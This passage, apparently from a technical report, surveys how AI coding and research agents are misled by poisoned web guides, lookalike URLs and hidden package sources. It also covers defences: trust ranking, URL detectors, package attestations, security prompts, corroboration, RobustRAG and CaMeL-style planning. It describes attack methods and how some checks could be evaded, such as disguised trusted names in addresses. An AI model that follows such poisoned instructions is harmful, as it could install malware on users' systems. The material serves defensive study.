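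The poisoned guide outranks the new project's genuine one because the tutorial links to it, perhaps in a reader's comment. Gyöngyi and colleagues recognised this weakness. They mention spammers who post links on message boards or set up "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as a copy of the Unix documentation, to attract genuine links and then pass the benefit to spam pages. A mostly correct installation guide could attract links in the same way.

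The researchers tested the method on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine's 2003 index. The first author examined 1,250 candidate seeds and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, company or government agency. The first author also judged a separate sample of sites. Of the 748 usable sites in that sample, 135 were spam. When the researchers grouped sites by score, the five most trusted groups contained virtually no spam. By contrast, almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam.

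TrustRank was much less useful for low-ranked sites. About 13 million of the sites, or 43%, had no links from other sites and therefore received no trust, whether good or bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because such sites rank low anyway. That is reasonable for popular searches, but an agent looking up a rare error message may find that only obscure pages mention it.

Search companies keep their current ranking methods secret, so TrustRank illustrates the principle but may not reflect how Google or a search API works today. Agents normally see an ordered list without trust scores, so the harness can reorder it only by using its own information.

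### Reputation that attackers can borrow

Link-based trust is assigned to a page or site, but the harmful step may come from a stranger who posted there. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, identifies this as the basic limit of judging sources. These defences use the publisher's identity to estimate whether the text is credible, and the attacker is using someone else's identity. Gyöngyi and colleagues had a similar problem in the TrustRank experiment, where they couldn't classify 22 of the 1,000 sites originally sampled as good or bad because the sites hosted many people's personal pages. They note that rating individual pages would avoid this difficulty, but a single forum page can contain both a good answer and a poisoned one.

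User-written pages often rank high in search results. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected ten results for each of 225 searches about consumer products. At least 52.4% of the first-place results came from forums, blogs and other sites where anyone with an account can post, compared with about a quarter of the results in second and third place. These were mostly Chinese pages about shopping, so the share for installation guides may be quite different.

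Luo and Chen replaced real brand names in the retrieved pages with invented ones, then asked 12 models for recommendations. Reordering the pages by credibility helped every model but removed only a sixth of the fake recommendations, probably because the altered pages kept their original addresses and therefore their reputations. The test fairly imitates an edited forum page but would understate how well ranking works against a criminal's new website.

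Ranking can matter a lot if it moves the bad page down. A single altered page in first place fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases, while the same page in second to tenth place succeeded in only 1–4%. But moving one page down wouldn't help much if the next result were poisoned too. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the fake product in 13–74% of cases.

Attackers can also borrow a site's reputation by hacking it. TrustRank's seeds had to belong to established institutions, partly because such sites should stay good for longer. But in the drug-search crawls, university sites stayed hacked longer than the other main types of site. A method that uses university sites as seeds would raise the rank of a poisoned page on a university's server until someone removed it.

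An expired domain keeps its link-based trust score when someone new registers it. The score falls only as other sites delete their links or the search service recognises that the domain has a new owner.

### Domain age and blocklists

Criminals often use new domains, so a harness can treat a recent registration date as a warning sign. This would have helped against the fake Gemini CLI and Claude Code sites, whose domains were new. But an attacker can register a domain and wait a few months before using it, and legitimate new projects also have new domains.

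A blocklist contains addresses already known to be harmful. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports using VirusTotal, which combined reports from 97 security vendors, to check 125,555 domains from search results. At least two vendors flagged 439 of the domains as malicious, or about one in 286. Blocking the tenth of these that appeared most often, about 44 domains, would have removed 59% of the malicious domains' appearances.

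The uncounted part of the problem may be larger, because the count includes only domains that security vendors had already flagged, and blocklists missed nearly all the hacked sites in the drug crawls. A blocklist also can't list all of GitHub or claude.ai over one malicious page, so it has to list individual addresses, which attackers can replace with almost no effort.

This table shows what each signal would be expected to show in the difficult cases.

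| Case | Link-based trust | Domain age | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's text on a reputable site | High | Old | Won't list the whole site |
| Hacked site | High | Old | May list it after a delay |
| Expired domain with a new owner | High at first | May look new or old | Lists it only after a report |
| Attacker's new lookalike site | Low | New | Lists it only after a report |
| Honest new project | Low | New | Doesn't list it |

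The domain age in the third row depends on how the attacker got the domain. The creation date normally resets if the registry deleted the domain before the attacker registered it, but a domain bought before deletion can keep its old date.

The last two rows look the same until somebody reports the lookalike site. This is a serious problem because many recent fake guides imitated new tools. To tell an honest new site from a fake one, a harness needs other evidence, such as a link from an account the developers are known to control.

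### Malicious-URL detectors

Detectors try to recognise harmful pages that aren't yet on a blocklist. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a URL detector as part of a filter for seven AI search products. They started with 70 answers that cited a malicious site without warning the user. After GPT-4o reviewed the answers, 64 still lacked a suitable warning. When an agent could also use the URL detector, only 12 lacked one.

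The detector used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, and was trained on 5,000 phishing addresses and 5,000 legitimate ones. It used features such as the length of the address, the domain's age, the time left on its registration and signs of trickery in the page's code. The filter added warnings to the original answer but left the malicious link in place. The warnings may be enough for a careful person, but an agent might follow the link anyway.

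The filter also wrongly flagged 368 benign URLs. Luo and colleagues report this as 34% of benign URLs, but it is 34% of all 1,069 URLs, including the malicious ones, so the rate among benign URLs must have been higher.

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025), the version of the study presented at the USENIX Security conference, compares XGBoost with two other detectors. HtmlLLM uses a language model to judge from a page's address and code whether the page is malicious. PhishLLM also uses a screenshot and is designed for phishing, which is only one of the harms in the data. The last column gives the estimated number of false alarms per malicious site caught, if one site in 286 were malicious.

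| Detector | Malicious URLs caught, of 83 | Benign URLs flagged, of 121 | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 83 | 83 | About 200 |
| HtmlLLM | 67 | 13 | About 40 |
| PhishLLM | 2 | 7 | About 700 |

XGBoost caught every malicious URL but also flagged more than two-thirds of the benign ones. HtmlLLM had the best balance, but a harness that blocked every page HtmlLLM flagged would still lose about one harmless page in nine, and nearly all the pages it blocked would be harmless. The last column may be too pessimistic, because the test URLs came from answers to risky queries, where benign pages are probably harder to recognise than usual.

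HtmlLLM avoids some false alarms because it is instructed not to flag popular forums, wikis and official documentation without clear evidence on the page. This rule is sensible for phishing, where a fake login form is fairly obvious. But an altered step in a forum answer may provide no clear evidence, so HtmlLLM would probably not flag it.

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models judge an address before opening it, which matters for agents whose search tool returns only titles and addresses. The researchers took known malicious domains and added reassuring words or a famous website's name elsewhere in the address, such as in the path after the domain. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3.1, on 61,845 of these addresses. Acceptance rates ranged from 32.9% to 99.9%, even though the researchers had told the models to watch for attacks. These models are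 now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Kong and colleagues then trained a small model called URLGuard to screen addresses, using 140 malicious and 140 normal examples from a shopping scenario. They tested it on nine other scenarios. On average, its acceptance rate for malicious addresses was 81 percentage points lower than that of the same model before training. It accepted no more than 14% of malicious addresses in seven scenarios, but 61% in music recommendation and 70% in weather.

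This evaluation used only malicious addresses, so a filter that rejected every address would have scored better than URLGuard. The result therefore doesn't show whether URLGuard is usable in practice. A program can solve part of the problem more simply by extracting the actual domain from an address and ignoring the persuasive words around it, which leaves less to mislead the model. Neither approach helps against an untrustworthy guide on a reputable domain.

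### What an allowlist costs

An allowlist restricts the agent to approved sites. This can work for well-known software, because users lose almost nothing by staying with approved sources. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an AI search product directed users to a malicious site to download the Chinese version of LINE, a popular messaging app. The detector flagged every link in the answer, and the filtering agent recommended Google's and Apple's app stores instead.

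For other questions, restricting sources can exclude a lot of useful material. User-written pages made up 17–23% of the addresses retrieved by the open-source research agents that Zhang and colleagues studied. Excluding these pages blocked the study's attack but made the agents' reports worse. A strict allowlist would exclude more, since only 20.6% of Luo and Chen's search results came from licensed media and brands' own sites, the two kinds of publisher it would most naturally include.

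The earlier estimate, from AIR's test, is that an agent opens a known malicious page about once in 530 searches. If an allowlist blocked all of these pages but lost the answer to one search in five (an invented figure), it would lose about 106 answers for each malicious page it blocked. That loss could be acceptable for an agent with access to a company's cloud accounts, but too high for an agent in an empty sandbox.

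A list of approved sites for coding agents would almost certainly have to include GitHub, where the FakeGit attackers put thousands of malicious repositories. Approving specific repositories would be much safer than approving the whole site, but somebody would have to maintain the longer list. Agents would again have the most trouble with rare errors and new tools, because nobody would have reviewed the relevant pages yet.

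### What a signed package proves

Packages can carry stronger evidence of origin than web pages. The publisher uses a secret key to create a digital signature from a fingerprint of the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it has not changed since.

A build attestation adds a signed statement about how a package was made. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, both support attestations that use Sigstore, an open-source signing system. The process works roughly like this:

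1. An automated build service turns a project's source code into a package.
2. The service proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that lasts only minutes. The publisher therefore doesn't have to protect a long-lived secret key.
3. The service signs the package's fingerprint and a statement naming the source repository and build process.
4. A public log records the signature, so others can later check when it was made and look for signatures that shouldn't exist.
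5. Before installation, a program can confirm that the file matches the fingerprint and that the attestation names the expected repository.

If the harness required a valid attestation from the genuine project's repository, that would help with one of the attacks that agents handled worst, in which the instructions add an unfamiliar package source. An attacker's server can offer a package with the same name as a genuine one, but it shouldn't be able to produce that attestation. The harness would then reject the fake without judging whether the server looked suspicious.

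An attestation doesn't show that the code is safe. A criminal can create a repository, put malware in it, build a package and get a valid attestation naming that repository. If the package's name resembles a popular one, an agent can mistake it for the popular package, and the signature will still be correct. The check is useful only if the agent already knows which repository to expect from a source other than the guide it is checking.

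Attackers can also take over a genuine project's build process. Bagmar and Saraf mention the compromise of Ultralytics, a package with 8.9 million downloads a month. Attackers abused its automated GitHub workflow to release versions that mined cryptocurrency. An attestation for a package built this way would correctly name the real repository. It would help investigators find out what happened, but wouldn't by itself protect anyone who installed the package.

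Many packages don't have attestations, so refusing every package without one would block a lot of legitimate software. A more practical rule is to treat a package as suspicious if it used to have attestations and now lacks one, or if its named repository changes. Bagmar and Saraf report that no coding agent used Sigstore to check a package before installing it, so agents currently get little protection from the attestations that already exist.

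Verifying a package's provenance also doesn't show that the rest of the guide is safe. The fake Gemini CLI page installed the genuine package, which could have passed every provenance check while the malware was already running.

### Provenance for ordinary web pages

Ordinary web pages have no widely used equivalent of a build attestation. The certificate behind a browser's padlock shows that the visitor has reached a particular domain and that nobody has altered the page on the way, but not who wrote the text. A lookalike site can get a valid certificate for its own name, and Anthropic's genuine certificate covered the malicious chats on claude.ai.

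The closest general standard is C2PA, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its "content credentials" are signed records that can accompany a file and list who signed it, which tools made it and how it was edited. The standard was designed mainly for images, video and audio. A credential on a screenshot in an installation guide would not cover the command printed below it.

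Extending signed credentials to the text of guides would help with some attacks. If a software company signed its installation page, a harness could detect a copy with a changed command, even on another domain. But an attacker could strip the credential from the altered copy, and as long as most honest guides are unsigned, a missing credential would be weak evidence of tampering. The attacker could also sign the copy under a different name, so the harness would need to know whose signature to expect, as with packages. It would also have to verify the credential before extracting plain text for the model, because extraction may discard it.

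Edit histories are more useful today, where they exist. GitHub records which account last changed each line of a README, and Wikipedia keeps every revision of an article. A harness could then be more cautious about an installation command that a new contributor changed yesterday. Web archives sometimes hold older copies of ordinary pages, and comparing one with the current page might reveal that an expired domain has a new owner. Neither method proves that the older version was safe, and a new page has no history to compare.

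### Security prompts

Telling an agent to be careful takes much less work than building a provenance system. Bagmar and Saraf tested three increasingly specific instructions on three OpenAI models in Codex, with five runs per model. They used two attacks from their main experiment: a package source hidden in a list of requirements, and an old version with a known security hole.

| Security instruction | Caught the hidden source | Caught the old version |
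|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Be careful about security | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Verify package names and sources | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Flag any source other than PyPI | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The specific instructions clearly helped with the hidden source. It's less clear that the general one did. With it, the models caught this attack in 5 of 15 runs, about the same rate as in the main experiment, where the same three models caught it in 9 of 30 runs with no security instruction.

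None of the instructions mentioned versions, and none made the agents reject the old version. Bagmar and Saraf then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check each version for known security holes. It refused to install the vulnerable package in all ten runs, compared with two out of ten without this instruction. They tested only one package this way, but the result supports their explanation that the models have relevant knowledge and don't apply it unless asked.

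A vague request for scepticism can do harm. In Luo and Chen's shopping tests, a prompt to be sceptical raised the rate at which the six closed models recommended fake products by an average of 24 percentage points, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a good reason to test a prompt before relying on it, though shopping is a different task and the result doesn't mean that security prompts make coding agents less safe.

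A security check can also come too late. Bagmar and Saraf let Sonnet install a malicious package ten times, then asked for a quick security review. Sonnet identified the problem every time, but the package had already run its code. npm's built-in check for known security holes also reports them after installation. In tests with 20 vulnerable packages, Claude Opus 4.8 relayed npm's warning every time, while GPT-5.5 did so once.

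### An automatic check before installation

To avoid relying on the model's attention, Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that inspects Python installation commands in Claude Code before they run. It makes seven checks:

- The package name isn't suspiciously close to that of a popular package.
- The package exists on PyPI.
- Its first release is at least 30 days old.
- The command uses only trusted package sources.
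- Any requirements file is free of hidden sources and vulnerable versions.
- The command doesn't switch the installer to a different configuration file.
- The requested version has no known security hole that a newer version fixes.

If any check fails, the program blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can then correct the command or ask the user.

The program caught 10 of the 11 attacks. It missed the one in which an error message recommends installing a package, because the package existed on PyPI and looked normal. The models had refused that package in every run. The best combination of model and harness also caught 10. It missed only the attack involving old versions, which the program finds by querying a public database, so using both would have caught all 11.

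These results show that the checks work as designed, but not how well they would do against new attacks. Bagmar and Saraf built the program with these 11 attacks in mind and acknowledge that they haven't tested it against an attacker who tries to get around it. The check in their published outline treats a package source as trusted if a trusted name appears anywhere in the address, so an attacker might get past it with a disguised address of the kind in *MalURLBench*. Comparing the exact domain would fix this.

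The name and source checks raised few false alarms in the one test run, flagging 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI (0.5%). All five had names that differ by one character from another real package's name, as tomli differs from toml. The URL detectors had a far higher false-alarm rate, probably because a package name is much simpler to check than a web page.

The rate would be higher for less typical installations. The 30-day rule flags every new package, even legitimate ones, and popular packages are a poor test of it. The default list of trusted sources contains only PyPI's own servers. More than 10,000 requirements files on GitHub use a separate server run by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and the program would block installations from that server until somebody added it to the list. Companies with private package servers would have to add those too. This is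 a small, one-off task for an organisation that knows which servers it uses, but an individual who gets the warning may not know whether to approve the server.

A bigger limitation is that the program checks only commands that install Python packages. It inspects commands for pip, the standard Python installer, including when they run through a tool called uv, but it misses some other uv commands that install packages without naming them. The fake Claude Code and Gemini CLI guides used commands that downloaded and ran malicious scripts directly, so the program would not have stopped them.

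## Corroboration across sources as a defence

Corroboration means accepting a claim or step only when independent sources agree on it. If one guide to a photo gallery error changes the gallery's time zone and three other guides to the same error don't, the change stands out. Corroboration could catch altered steps that look normal on their own, including download-and-run commands that a package checker misses. It fails when one person wrote several of the sources, or when there are too few sources to compare.

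### What a majority adds

Suppose five guides answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program needs a certain extra package, and each guide is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three guides are right:

P = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

Following the majority cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires each guide to be right more often than not. If each guide were right only 40% of the time, following the majority would lower accuracy to about 32%.

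Suppose one attacker writes some of the five guides and gives the same wrong answer in each. The other guides are still right 80% of the time.

| Guides the attacker wrote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 81.9% |
| 2 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 0% |

A single poisoned guide removes nearly all the benefit of consulting five. With three, the attacker always wins, however good the other two are.

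Honest sources can also share errors, for example because they all relied on the same outdated manual. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for adjusting for shared errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and any two have correlation ρ, then k sources count as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five sources count as about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand count as less than two.

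The formula also applies to an agent that reads one page several times to check its reading. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.72 between a language-model agent's errors when it repeatedly extracts information from the same document. At that correlation, any number of readings is worth at most 1.4 independent readings.

### One attacker, many pages

Peer-to-peer networks spread work across many computers for protection. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes how one hostile participant can pose as many and gain control of a large share of such a network. It shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources.

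The web has no such authority for authors. At the $5 per page assumed in the forecasts, three matching guides cost $15. Getting all three into the results an agent reads is harder, though attackers once held comparable shares of the results for drug searches. For a rare error message, three new pages might be most of the pages that exist. An attacker can also avoid the ranking problem by adding the same advice to several forum threads that already rank.

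Counting pages therefore measures how much effort somebody put into publishing a claim. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* defines an extra report as worthless if it carries no information about the truth beyond the reports already accepted. An agent can rarely calculate whether a report adds such information, so it has to look for signs of copying.

### Detecting copies

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for databases that disagree. The method treats shared mistakes as much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because independent sources can agree simply by being correct but seldom make the same mistake.

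Invented figures can illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time and, when wrong, picks at random from ten wrong answers, while a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source.

| What two sources share | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |

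The method starts with a guess about which answers are right and uses that guess to estimate which sources copied from which others. It then gives suspected copiers less weight and estimates the right answers again. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

The idea partly carries over to guides. Two honest guides often contain the same installation command because both took it from the official page, so a matching command is weak evidence that one copied the other. If both also add the same obscure download server, the same person probably wrote both or one guide copied the other. But the method works best on sources that share many answers, and two short guides may have only three or four in common. A correct but little-known fix that appears in two places would also look like copying.

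Comparing the text itself is simpler, but rewording defeats it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a detector that looks for shared five-word sequences in news articles. The detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 600 versions reworded by language models.

They then checked how many of the names, dates and figures in a report were missing from an earlier one. This test caught 81–91% of the reworded copies and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When a model added invented details to the copies, the test caught 74%. It would probably do worse on how-to guides, because honest guides to the same program have to use the same package names, version numbers and commands.

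Even a good copy detector can fail if an attacker publishes enough copies. If it misses 8% of copies, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule requiring two apparently separate sources accepted 57% of the copied lies for this reason. It also rejected half of the true claims, because only one source had reported them.

### Whether models mistake copies for agreement

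Metales and colleagues also gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had nothing in memory to check them against. An agent installing an unfamiliar package is in a similar position. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
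|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Copies had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which an attacker can produce with any chatbot. When the note was included, it rejected true claims as well as false ones, so it seems to have treated the note as a general warning.

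Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts from a government agency and from social media users. Most models preferred the agency's version when each version appeared once. When the social media version appeared twice, all 13 preferred it, even if both copies came from the same user. But when a single copy was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the agency's version, so they were apparently responding to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it. Prompting the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences.

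These models are all fairly old. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on an artificial problem with two sources that each issued three reports. They told the models how closely the reports from one source were related, then added an instruction to count each source only once. Both models followed it almost exactly. Counting each source once gives the right answer when the reports are pure copies, but when the reports erred independently, the instruction made both models' probability estimates worse because they discarded real evidence. Current models can apply a rule about copies, but somebody still has to work out which pages are copies.

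A model may recognise that sources share an origin and still give them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models giving too much credit to several medical papers from the same clinical trial. Using several agents doesn't solve the problem either if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time under majority voting, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

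Agents that can search for more evidence often don't use that ability to check what they have already found. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added misleading documents to the search results of research agents working on 100 tasks. One document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. Further documents made little difference, so an attacker targeting these agents wouldn't need to plant false documents in most of the search results.

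The agents' models could recognise the documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with search tools, including the three that ran the open-source agents, all identified as misleading when asked directly. The researchers tried prompting agents to treat everything they found as unverified until they had corroborated it. They also tried having another agent check the finished report claim by claim. Both methods reduced the number of false conclusions but did not eliminate them.

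### Answering from each page separately

Several defences keep pages apart so that one bad page can't influence how the model reads the others. Their designers built them for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from documents that a search has returned. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced one called RobustRAG. Its keyword version works like this:

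1. The model answers the question ten times, using a different search result each time. It can reply that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages.

The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG takes a vote. If the leading answer on the untouched pages is ahead by more votes than the attacker has pages, the attacker can't change the result. For written answers, the researchers worked out every set of keywords that an attacker could make RobustRAG keep, and checked the answer the model gave with each set. They call a question certified if all those answers are correct.

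With one corrupted page in ten, the defence was certified for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of those with short written answers. The guarantee assumes a known limit on the number of corrupted pages and can hold only if useful honest pages outnumber them, so there was no guarantee when five of the ten pages were corrupt.

In actual attacks, RobustRAG kept the success rate at or below 15%, compared with more than 90% in the worst cases without it. It lowered accuracy by up to seven percentage points on short questions and considerably more on written biographies, and made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, later retested it. With one model, attacks succeeded 9–11% of the time on simple factual questions but 26–31% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages. Xiang and colleagues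 hadn't designed RobustRAG for such questions.

RobustRAG ignores search rank because its designers assume that an attacker can manipulate it. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses rank, on the grounds that a top position is harder to get. Like RobustRAG, it answers from each page separately, and it drops pages that don't help. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it keeps the one with higher-ranked pages. The main model then answers from the full text of the pages in that group.

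If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this method would keep all the honest pages and no others whenever honest pages were in the majority. Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for an imperfect checker. If at most a fifth of the pages are corrupt and the checker's error rates stay below certain limits, the chance of keeping a corrupt page shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that the checker's errors are independent.

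The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini on factual questions, with one of ten pages containing an instruction to give a wrong answer.

| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | Bad page ranked first | Bad page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced this model's accuracy here, and its extra checks took less than a second per question in tests on smaller models. It is weaker when a bad page ranks high. In a version for 50 results, which samples high-ranked pages more often, the bad page reached the final selection 61% of the time when it ranked first and 1% when it ranked last.

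Shen and colleagues also designed an attack on their own system. If the right answer is A, the poisoned page makes the model answer "A or B", which the checker seldom treats as contradicting A. This raised the top-ranked page's selection rate from 61% to 72%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it wrote the final answer.

### Why guides are harder than facts

That failed attack could be much more dangerous in a guide. A factual question has one answer, so adding a wrong alternative to the right one weakens the attack. In a guide, an attacker can keep all the correct steps and add a harmful one, and an agent that follows the guide will carry out all of them. The extra step may not contradict the honest guides, which don't mention it, so a checker that looks only for contradictions could accept the page.

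Requiring every step to appear in several guides would catch a malicious step added to one guide, but it would also reject many correct steps. Legitimate guides may differ on whether to clear the cache before or after updating a library, use different package managers, or omit steps that some operating systems don't need. RobustRAG's keyword method would lose the order of the steps, and combining steps from different guides can produce a procedure that nobody has tested. A newer defence, *PRA-RAG* (2026), limits how far poisoned passages can shift an answer's overall meaning, but it may miss a changed package name because that barely alters a guide's meaning.

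There may also be too few relevant pages to compare. Shen and colleagues found that only 19–31% of their Google search excerpts contained the right answer, even though the questions came from standard tests of factual knowledge. At that rate, only two or three of every ten excerpts would be useful, and three poisoned pages could match or outnumber them. A rare error message may have only one relevant page, which leaves the agent nothing to check it against, or two that disagree, which leaves no majority.

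RobustRAG's filter also gets weaker when few pages give an answer. In the settings for short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least a fifth of the answers, but never in more than three. With ten answers, it has to appear in two, but with five it only has to appear in one, so the filter keeps every keyword, including the attacker's.

Sometimes the page that disagrees with all the others is right. When a new release breaks something, the first correct fix may be a single comment from a developer, while dozens of older guides recommend a method that no longer works. Most of the old guides could also recommend a version with a known security hole. In Metales and colleagues' simulation, when 80% of true claims had only one source, the rule requiring two sources accepted just 22% of the true claims and more than 40% of the copied lies.

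### Checking a package name and its source

An agent can avoid some of these problems by checking individual facts from a guide instead of comparing whole procedures. Package names and download sources are good facts to check because each has a definite answer that someone is in a position to know.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install Pixelheron, a fictional Python image library. The agent finds two tutorials, then looks up the project's official site and its entry in the PyPI registry.

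| Source | Package name | Where to download it | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official site | pixelheron | PyPI | The project |
| PyPI entry | pixelheron | PyPI | The owner of that package name |
| Tutorial 1 | pixelheron | PyPI, plus an outside server for "faster downloads" | Unknown |
| Tutorial 2 | pixelheron | PyPI, plus the same outside server | Unknown |

All four agree on the name. They split two against two on the outside server, and one more tutorial from the same attacker would give the server a majority. The agent should therefore not take a vote. It could proceed like this:

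1. **Find the official site independently.** The agent shouldn't rely on a link in either tutorial, because an attacker could link to a lookalike site. It can look for the project's site in the PyPI entry or in documentation it already has reason to trust.
2. **Check the link in both directions.** Anyone can upload a package to PyPI and link to a famous project's site. The official site also has to name that exact package.
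3. **Compare the names character by character.** PyPI allows only one project to use a given name, but an attacker can register a similar one. Finding a package on PyPI shows that it exists, not that it's the right one.
4. **Compare the download sources.** The official site doesn't mention the outside server. Two tutorials recommending the same unusual server are probably not independent, and neither author has any special knowledge of where the project publishes its files.
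5. **Install without the outside server.** If that fails, the agent should report the disagreement to the user instead of adding the server to make the installation work.

In this procedure, the registry acts as Douceur's central authority, since it controls who can publish under each name. The procedure would have helped against the outside package server that most of Bagmar and Saraf's agents accepted. The same project normally controls both the official site and the PyPI entry, so they aren't independent sources. An attacker who takes over the project could change both at once, and signed packages wouldn't necessarily reveal the attack.

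The agent also has to check every command in the guide, not just the one that installs the package. The package on the fake Gemini CLI page would have passed all five steps, and the agent would have noticed the malware only by comparing the other server address in the command with the official instructions.

None of the experiments described here tested agents on this kind of comparison. Evidence from research agents suggests that a general instruction to corroborate wouldn't make agents do it reliably, so it would be safer for the harness to extract package names and addresses and compare them itself. The harness would still have no official source to check for some steps, such as a stranger's fix for a rare error, and reading more pages may not settle whether those steps are safe.

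## Limits on what a page can make an agent do

Some agents will accept an unsafe step if they can't determine from other sources whether it is safe. Defenders can still limit the harm by restricting what the agent can do after it reads the page. In the strictest designs, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. These designs stop many attacks, but an agent that needs a how-to guide can't finish its plan until it has read one.

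### Planning before reading

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the task and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on this idea. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder:

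1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: get the email, extract an address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns one value, which must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same label, because it came from the email.
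5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the actions in a plan made from the user's request and other trusted information. The email can change a value or determine which of the planned branches runs, but it can't add an action. If it contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the agent won't delete them, because the plan has no step that deletes files.

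The guarantee doesn't cover whether the values are correct. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that separating the two models stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value that the plan uses. CaMeL's labels and policies address this problem, but somebody has to write and maintain the policies.

How much the defence reduces task completion depends on how much the planner knows in advance. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted CaMeL to teams of agents, attack success fell from 12.9% with no defence to zero, and the drop in completed tasks tended to be smaller with more capable models. Their agents used tools with clear functions, such as one that sends an email.

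Agents that operate a computer by clicking have a harder job, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for situations such as a cookie banner. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 on a benchmark with simpler tools. They report that the defended agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure allows five attempts at each of 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. On the first attempt, the defended agent completed 28% of them.

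### Baya

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, avoid much of this loss by giving the planner a better description of each website. Their agent, Baya, works like this:

1. Before any task, people build a list of the operations a website supports, such as searching for a product or posting a reply. The list specifies each operation's inputs, results and possible errors.
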